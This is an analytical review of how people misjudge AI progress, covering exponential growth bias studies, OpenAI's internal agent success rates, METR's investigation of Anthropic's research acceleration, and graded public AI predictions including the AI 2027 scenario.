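*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, a later paper in the same line of research, describes a model that fitted participants' answers. If the true series multiplies by e^b at each step, participants continued it as though it multiplied by αe^(βb), where α was 1 or slightly more and β was typically below 0.2. For example, the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 multiplies by about 2.7 at each step, so b is 1 and the value five steps later is about 22,000. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person would multiply by only 1.22 each time and answer about 400, less than the 613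 they would get by adding the last gain, 93, five more times.

As that paper's title indicates, showing people more of the series did not help. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people did much better with falling series. About a quarter of its participants who worked with numbers gave statistically correct answers, so the bias is common but far from universal.

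Later researchers found the same bias during the coronavirus epidemic. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of known cases on each of five days in March 2020. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. They were estimating the recent past, which shows that people can misjudge growth they have just lived through.

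The scale of a chart strongly affects how well people predict exponential growth. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* tested 122 people with 20 figures each while the epidemic was in the news. They still underestimated the growth badly on ordinary axes, but much less on logarithmic ones, where equal distances represent equal multiplications and exponential growth appears as a straight line. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested 521 people and found that they extrapolated linear trends precisely and with little bias.

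The choice of AI measure matters for the same reason. Epoch AI's capability index has recently risen by roughly the same amount each year, so extending it in a straight line is sensible. Extending METR's time horizon in a straight line produces the error in the table above, even though both measure much the same progress.

### Tests of the bias on AI

Some commentators attribute low forecasts of AI progress to this bias. For instance, the Foundation for American Innovation's *empiricists vs extrapolators* describes people's repeated underestimates as "exponential blindness". The experiments above cannot establish that the bias causes low AI forecasts, because they used invented series, epidemics or graphs rather than AI progress.

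In his University of Utah doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting*, Meikle (2018) tested the idea on AI itself and got mixed results. He asked members of the public when computers would do various tasks, including four that he counted as already done. The median answers for those four were all in the future. People expected a computer to beat a professional at poker in 2020, although one had done so in 2017, and to identify types of cancer in 2030, although he dated that to 2016. Between 5% and 15% said computers would never do these things. But people may not have heard about these achievements, which is different from misjudging a growth rate. The cancer case is also debatable, since Meikle's introduction supports it with a television interview about IBM's Watson system.

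His next study was a more direct test. Meikle expected the public to give later dates than AI experts had given in earlier surveys, but the public gave earlier ones. The public's median date for an even chance of machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person was 2040, while the experts' was 2045. For a computer passing an hour-long Turing test, in which it must pass for a human in typed conversation, the public's date was 2030 and the experts' was 2040. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had answered several years earlier, but it doesn't support the view that growth bias makes ordinary people expect AI later than experts do.

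The bias was clear when Meikle switched to money and asked 455 people to guess, without calculating, what one dollar would become at a fixed yearly return. At 10% a year for 20 years, the answer is $6.73, and 61% of people guessed too low. The median error was $3.73, the same error a person would make by adding ten cents a year instead of compounding. At 50% a year, the answer is $3,325, the median error was $3,285, and nearly 98% guessed too low. The eightfold yearly growth in the example above is faster than any rate he tested.

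Meikle also examined whether people resist unwelcome conclusions. In one experiment, 802 participants estimated how intelligent computers were at the time, compared with either humans or chimpanzees, and how fast computers were improving each year. He then showed them what their answers implied about computers' intelligence after 50 years and asked how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7. Agreement averaged 4.29 for the comparison with humans and 4.54 for the comparison with chimpanzees. Among those who had chosen growth of at least 50% a year, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89.

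Meikle later published a paper on these biases with Bryan Bonner. University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* (2024) reports that people reject the unwelcome implications of fast progress even when they chose the growth rate themselves. The dissertation's averages show milder resistance. Both groups were slightly above the midpoint of the scale, though people accepted the conclusion about humans a little less readily.

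### Errors in opposite directions

The developers in METR's first trial overestimated how much AI was helping them, whereas growth bias makes people underestimate how quickly a quantity will grow. These errors need not cancel out, because they concern different things.

People who misjudge how much AI helps them can also miss its progress. Suppose a returning developer believed throughout 2025 that AI saved 20% of the time. If we take METR's estimates at face value, that belief was badly wrong at the start of the year and about right by the end. The developer would have noticed no improvement, even though AI's effect on how long the work took had shifted by 37 percentage points. METR has not shown that anyone's beliefs followed this path, but this is one way an enthusiastic daily user could sincerely report that nothing had changed.

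A low forecast also doesn't prove that the forecaster has growth bias. The classic experiments had a correct answer because the experimenters chose the growth rule, but nobody knows the rule for AI, and a forecaster may have good reasons to expect a slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts for METR's 80% horizon, which rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3 or 3.5 hours by December, could reflect either growth bias or a reasoned expectation of slower growth. If the horizon had just doubled from 45 minutes in four months, adding another 45 minutes in each of the next two four-month periods would give 3 hours, which would look like growth bias. But the forecasts also fit steady exponential growth with a doubling time of six and a half to eight months. Distinguishing these explanations would require asking the forecasters what growth rate they expected and checking whether their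 numbers followed from it.

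## Records of AI at real work

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Google began to publish how often AI agents succeed at the tasks their own staff give them. These figures are the best evidence for the sceptical user, because they come from ordinary work and do not depend on anyone's impression of working faster. At OpenAI, agents still fail at more than half of the tasks that would take a person over two hours, which is far worse than benchmark results suggest. But their success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October.

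### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI released its first figures on 6 September 2026, covering sessions from January to July in which members of its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure, used coding agents. An AI classifier assessed whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a human would take, but did not time people on the same work. It excluded tasks whose outcome it could not establish, and chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

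A success in that report could include human help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI changed its method for the November update, so the two sets of figures do not form one series. In November, OpenAI gave the share of tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
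|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In September the company had also said it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that fails at almost two-thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks when left alone is far from being an intern that needs no supervision.

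Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of the update.

| Kind of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
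| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Two OpenAI researchers could therefore disagree completely about the tools and both be describing their own work accurately.

These differences also mean that the average can rise without any improvement in the agents. Suppose researchers gave agents only two kinds of task, monitoring and serving code. If monitoring made up 20% of the tasks, the overall success rate would be 36%. If it grew to 60% and the agents got no better at either kind, the rate would be 57%. OpenAI's September report found a similar shift, with agents' work growing especially in monitoring and technical help, the two kinds they do best. Watching a training run can also take a person hours without being very difficult, so the success rate for long tasks may have risen the most from this shift.

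Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. But OpenAI also found that researchers delegated more high-level work as the agents improved. If tasks of a given length became harder, the published rates understate the agents' progress. Giving every new model the same sample of old tasks would separate the agents' progress from changes in the tasks.

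### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares the companies' records with what benchmarks predict. He estimates the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He finds about 9 minutes at Google, whose DeepMind division published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

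Naam bases his benchmark estimates on the rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's capability index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. The estimates are roughly nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's figure, and six hours, which is 41 times Google's. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100. He attributes the gap largely to automatic scoring, which favours clear-cut tasks over the messier ones that make up much of a working day.

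If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, it would amount to a delay. Agents would manage nine-hour real tasks in about 20 months if the length they can handle doubled every four months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% length rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. Google's chart covers only one period, so it cannot confirm this.

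### How much of the gap is real

Part of the gap comes from the benchmark estimate. Naam got the nine hours by extending the rule of thumb to newer models, and nobody measured it. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for an early Claude Mythos Preview, which is about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The rest of the 33-fold difference depends on the rule still holding for models stronger than those it came from.

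METR and OpenAI may also base their task lengths on people with different levels of expertise. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, whereas an OpenAI researcher already knows the code. Naam acknowledges that an expert might be as much as ten times faster. OpenAI defines its lengths as the time "a human" would take and does not say how expert that person is. If its estimates assume an expert, a full tenfold correction would reduce the gaps to about three and four times. Naam is right that even this would not close the gaps, but at most about two doublings would remain, or eight months at the benchmark pace.

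The choice of 80% matters most for his claim about growth. One can put METR's S-shaped curve through OpenAI's two November rates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of their ranges:

| Length of task at which agents succeed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% of the time | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

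The 50% length grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to the benchmark pace. The 80% length grew by less than a third. The curve became flatter because the odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones.

These figures are rough, because two points determine the whole curve and both are for tasks of over two hours, so the 80% lengths are extrapolations. The October value also matches Naam's partly by luck, since his is corrected for impossible requests and this one is not. Even so, the calculation suggests that the slow growth he found may be specific to reliability at short tasks, and that agents' ability to sometimes finish longer tasks has grown about as fast as benchmarks imply.

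Impossible requests lower the 80% length because they fail however short they are. Correcting for them raises the October figure from 16 minutes to 26 if one request in ten is impossible, and to 44 if one in five is. A benchmark estimate of nine hours would still be 12 times as long as the 44-minute figure, which supports Naam's view that the correction does not change his main conclusion.

METR's early data gave little sign of a widening gap. According to a review on emptysqua.re, METR's original time-horizon paper found that messy tasks hindered AI systems more than people, but that the systems were improving at a similar rate on messy and neat tasks. Naam's evidence is newer than that 2025 paper. As Naam grants, *AI 2027* also said that real tasks might be much harder for AI than benchmark tasks of the same length.

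For someone deciding what work to hand to an agent, the 80% figure is usually more useful, because a tool that fails half the time needs constant checking. If a user finds agents dependable only for 15-minute jobs, OpenAI's own data support that finding, but the user may be wrong to conclude that agents have barely improved.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the main evidence that progress has sped up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR spent eleven weeks at the company, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on computing power, staff numbers, AI use and benchmark scores. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

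Its main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up, since it started behind the leading companies. OpenAI's results fit a smaller acceleration. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's internal index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's rate is only 17%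 higher, and even that difference is uncertain because the indexes use different benchmarks.

Anthropic's index also consists of tasks that are easy to check. Infobae reports that METR warned the index could therefore exaggerate the real improvement. METR's finding and Naam's are compatible if models are improving faster on well-specified problems but remain unreliable at messy work.

Most users could not have seen all of this acceleration. METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi discusses the public models in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI speeding up the development of better AI. He concedes that those models alone could fit a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. A daily user in October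 2026 could have been right that the available tools were improving at the usual rate even if Anthropic's internal models were improving much faster.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration by October 2026, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. A pace of 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would give a pace of about 1.7. The AI Futures Project used that figure for the new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

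METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. The evidence that AI caused it is less direct. It includes informal Slack polls at Anthropic, in which employees using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

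METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Programmers in METR's own developer trial felt faster while working more slowly, which is another reason to distrust such answers.

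Even if the staff were right about some of their work, the company as a whole would speed up much less. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other 45% unchanged. The faster part would take about 5% of the original total time, so all the work together would take about 50%, making the company only about twice as fast. Any further gain would have to come mainly from speeding up the other 45%.

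This judgement is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, which originally ran to about 100 pages. According to Zvi, the removed material included a detailed description of the data METR saw and METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

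Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but thought it was hard to say exactly how much.

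Some readers drew firmer conclusions. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) judged that the company appeared to have crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report. Her reading is reasonable on METR's central estimate, but METR also said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3.

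According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much of the gain came from AI. This can be reconciled with METR's finding, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

Spending and AI's contribution to research also overlap. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at the company's list prices, up 62% from September. An economist could count that use as a larger research input, while METR could count it as AI speeding up research. The distinction matters to forecasters because it affects whether the acceleration can continue. If better models produce better research for the same money, each advance could speed up the next. If most of the gain comes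 from buying more, it will slow when budget growth does. Another year of 62% monthly growth would bring the median researcher's use to nearly $800,000 a day, so spending will have to grow more slowly.

### More activity than output

AI can greatly increase how much work people do without increasing what they finish by nearly as much. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that with AI, coding activity rose far more than software releases. Progress would therefore have looked much greater if measured by the amount of code written than by new software released.

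OpenAI's data show a similar contrast. Between May and October, agents' working time per researcher grew 11-fold, to 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. Yet the company's index of model capability rose at a pace not much above Epoch AI's figure for the industry. OpenAI cautions that it also had more computing power for experiments, and that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort as agents take over the rest.

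Choosing what to try seems to be one of those tasks. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, while models helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

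OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly despite the failures. In one poll, 27 of 28 preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. Failed attempts may do them little harm, since they can run several agents at once and discard bad results. A user who has to check every answer personally, or who cannot easily tell a good result from a bad one, will get much less from the same model.

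### Extending the record by a year

OpenAI's success rates give a forecaster something specific to predict. The no-change forecast for October 2027 is 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight. A trend forecast can extend the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which keeps the result below 100%:

| Pace after October 2026 | 2 to 4 hours | 4 to 8 hours |
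|---|---|---|
| No change | 46% | 35% |
| Half the March–October pace | 68% | 62% |
| Same pace | 84% | 83% |

If the fitted 80% length kept growing at its March-to-October pace, it would reach only about 26 minutes by October 2027. But if agents succeed at 84% of tasks that take two to four hours, their 80% length must be around three hours or more. Forecasts based on the same seven months of data can therefore differ about sevenfold, depending on which quantity the forecaster extends.

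The success rates are the safer choice because OpenAI observed them, whereas the 80% lengths depend on a curve extended below the range of the data. But a shift towards easier kinds of task could have raised the success rates too, which is a reason to expect results below the same-pace forecasts of 84% and 83%. The record also covers only seven months at one company, whose researchers get new models early and spend far more on them than most users can.

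METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of an obstacle that would stop progress within the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. Anyone forecasting almost no improvement by October 2027 would therefore need to explain why the recent gains would stop. Even if gains continued at the same pace, agents would still fail at about one in six half-day tasks, so people would have to check work in which a mistake could have serious consequences.

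## Public predictions by individuals and companies

From the 1950s to 2025, people who publicly predicted when AI would reach human level or take over a whole line of work mostly named a year that was too early, but predictions of AI test scores and company revenue over the past two years have mostly been too low. Few public predictions include both a deadline and a way to check whether they came true, and forecasters often grade their own predictions.

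### The first promises

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work" that a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". Simon's deadline passed in 1985. Minsky gave no exact date, but the roughly sixty years since his prediction are longer than a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, though he later said he had been misquoted.

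Simon was also too early about chess, a much narrower question. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. Russell and Norvig, whose chess forecast was right, had thirty years of ratings to extrapolate from.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Simon's and Minsky's predictions are famous partly because they were so wrong, so they may not be typical. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined a larger set in *How We're Predicting AI*. Two researchers had searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, and collected 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with abilities comparable to a human's. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range and the year by which the probability reached 50% if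 the predictor gave a probability.

The study classed 62 of its 95 predictions as expert. Of these, 21 (34%) expected AI to arrive 16 to 25 years after they were made, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). If the predicted dates were spread evenly over the next fifty years, only 20% would fall in any ten-year band. The 15 predictions that had already failed clustered in much the same way. One proposed explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work sound important but is too distant to embarrass the researcher if it proves wrong.

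Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to possibly save them. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so they rejected the idea.

They had expected poor predictions. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat similar tasks and quickly learn whether they were right, but nobody gets such feedback when predicting the arrival of a machine that has never existed. They also argued that people can predict when work will be finished far better when it mainly takes labour and money than when it needs a new idea, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

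### The misread column

A mistake produced the study's most striking finding, that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The study had apparently used a column that recorded how someone had reached a prediction, and counted everyone marked "expert authority" as an expert. An AI researcher who relied on a model or an argument could therefore be counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was an error.

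Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the predictor's field:

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He thought that every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away, but warned that the data were very sparse. The differences between the groups are now more noticeable than the similarities. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data, which keeps 65 predictions after removing duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, though these groups had only 13 and 16 members.

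The cleaned data support rejecting the lifetime theory. If people predicted that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, older people would predict shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was only −0.017. The data also confirm that the earliest forecasters were unusually optimistic. All six predictions from before 1980 had waits below the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

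The corrected figures show that the people closest to AGI research expected AGI sooner. It is too early to tell whether those people knew more, because neither group's median date has arrived. AI Impacts also notes that when predictions are spread over a century, many of them must be wrong, although the set as a whole may still be informative.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) added five case studies, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field and Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement, as the chess forecasts had suggested.

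### Recent predictions that were too fast

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed, and radiologists still read scans. In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is a better defence of his prediction than of his advice, because hospitals that had followed the advice would now have too few radiologists.

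Dario Amodei's prediction about code is harder to grade. In March 2025 he said, "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code." jessicata, who collects and grades AI predictions each year on the forum LessWrong, marked it "False in the relevant sense" when the six months ran out. Commenters disagreed about what he had been counting. A script that prints endless lines could make the claim true for lines of code worldwide, so jessicata preferred to count code that big technology companies had adopted, and expected AI's share of it to be below 90%. One commenter thought Amodei had meant economically useful code, since he was talking about jobs. Another linked to an evaluation that found the claim false even at Anthropic, where Amodei says it came true.

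Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". jessicata graded this "mostly false", noting that models' uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and otherwise "next year for sure", meaning by the end of 2026. In late 2026 even the best models failed to meet the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees, so this prediction will almost certainly fail too. Because Musk said "for sure" this time rather than "probably", a miss would get a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

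Anthropic, as a company, also expects "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. This AI would match or exceed the abilities of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines and could work independently for hours, days or even weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but calls the prediction imprecise and unlikely to come true. A commenter on jessicata's list pointed out that Anthropic is promising only work that a prizewinner could do in at most a few weeks, whereas prizewinning discoveries take years. This reading makes the forecast much easier to satisfy.

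jessicata graded eleven predictions about 2025. Eight were too fast, including one that AI would score 75% that year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The best score was 37.2%. The one that was clearly too slow was her own. She had thought that models might solve one particular word puzzle but would probably fail a similar one that people find easy. She later wrote that she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models.

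### Recent predictions that were too slow

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that his numbers were mostly too low. He made most of these forecasts from August 2025 onwards, as a member of an expert panel:

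| Measure | Todd's forecast | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026; 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | On track, in his view |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Possibly too high |

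Todd gives two main reasons why his forecasts were too low. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also treated equal percentage-point gains in scores as equal progress. The same progress that doubles a score from 2% to 4% would take it from 10% to 20%, but he had been thinking of a rise from 10% to 12%. Todd studies AI trends for a living, but this mistake resembles exponential growth bias. He correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output or employment by now.

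AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Another forecaster on jessicata's list had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve one in 2025, which did not happen. If the proof is valid, Todd's squared error is 0.86, compared with 0.36 for the other forecaster.

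In 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, thought it likely that AI systems would become "world-class mathematicians" within a year. Todd dates this forecast to July and reports that Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". If the test is solving a Millennium problem, Schmidt was about two months too early, and Marcus's dismissal looks much less accurate.

Marcus has done well on a more specific claim. He has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about whether AI will manage most of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. In 2025 Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of that year, and said he would not be shocked if none were reliably solved. jessicata graded this prediction correct, because AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task but not four of the others. A commenter thought Claude Opus 4.5 could probably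 also pass the coding task, which requires more than 10,000 lines of reliable, bug-free code, but Marcus would still be right in that case.

### AI 2027 and its pace of progress

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it gives so many dates and numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, published it in April 2025 with the forecaster Eli Lifland and others. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding at the leading company around the start of 2027 and improves itself to superintelligence by the end of the year. Kokotajlo already had a good forecasting record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author helped write the scenario, describes Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the following years as "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" when read as history in 2025.

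The scenario's self-assessment uses a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that reality is on schedule and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had a leading company reaching $500 billion by June, but OpenAI was at that level in October. Counting in whole months, the rise took about six months instead of two, a pace of roughly a third.

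In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. They based this on averaging by category, which gave results from 58% to 66%. They considered averaging the individual predictions a worse indicator; it gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In July they added that newer data suggested about 75%.

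Individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. METR's 80% time horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the scenario's 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error.

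Second Thoughts, a blog, objected that the 65% figure mostly reflected benchmark scores, data centres and other measures only indirectly related to what AI can do in practice. The scenario's authors themselves put a more direct measure, how much AI speeds up research on AI software, at only 17% of what they had predicted. One of them replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. The authors attribute the low research figure mainly to a revised estimate of AI's effect in early 2025, before the scenario began, which means they had overestimated the starting point rather than the growth.

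The multiplier can be turned into dates by stretching the scenario's calendar from April 2025. Assuming a constant pace, this gives:

| Pace | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo did not expect a constant pace, because they thought computing power and staff would grow more slowly. In February, their adjusted dates for a 65% pace were mid-2028 and mid-2030.

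In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the grade to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 65%, because they had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. SWE-bench had been one of the slowest measures, so part of the improvement may come from removing it. They also acknowledged clear misses, including the scenario's prediction that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently had not happened. Their largest numerical error was on public attention to AI, which had not increased at all in the survey they had chosen.

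### How the authors' own dates moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland never confidently forecast the scenario. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Their medians moved later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. In this table, an "automated coder" is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
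|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AGI | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | AGI | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that *The Guardian* and others misreported the group's move to later dates. They compared the year the group had previously considered most likely with a new median, and presented results from Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median did move later, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but by less than a comparison with 2027 suggests. In July 2025, Lifland moved his forecast later by two years because of corrections to the group's model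 and evidence that AI could slow programmers down.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the reversal. New models had stayed on the fast trend in METR's time horizons, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

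The group's model is very sensitive to such choices. It has 33 parameters, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Changing the one that sets whether the horizon's growth accelerates could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

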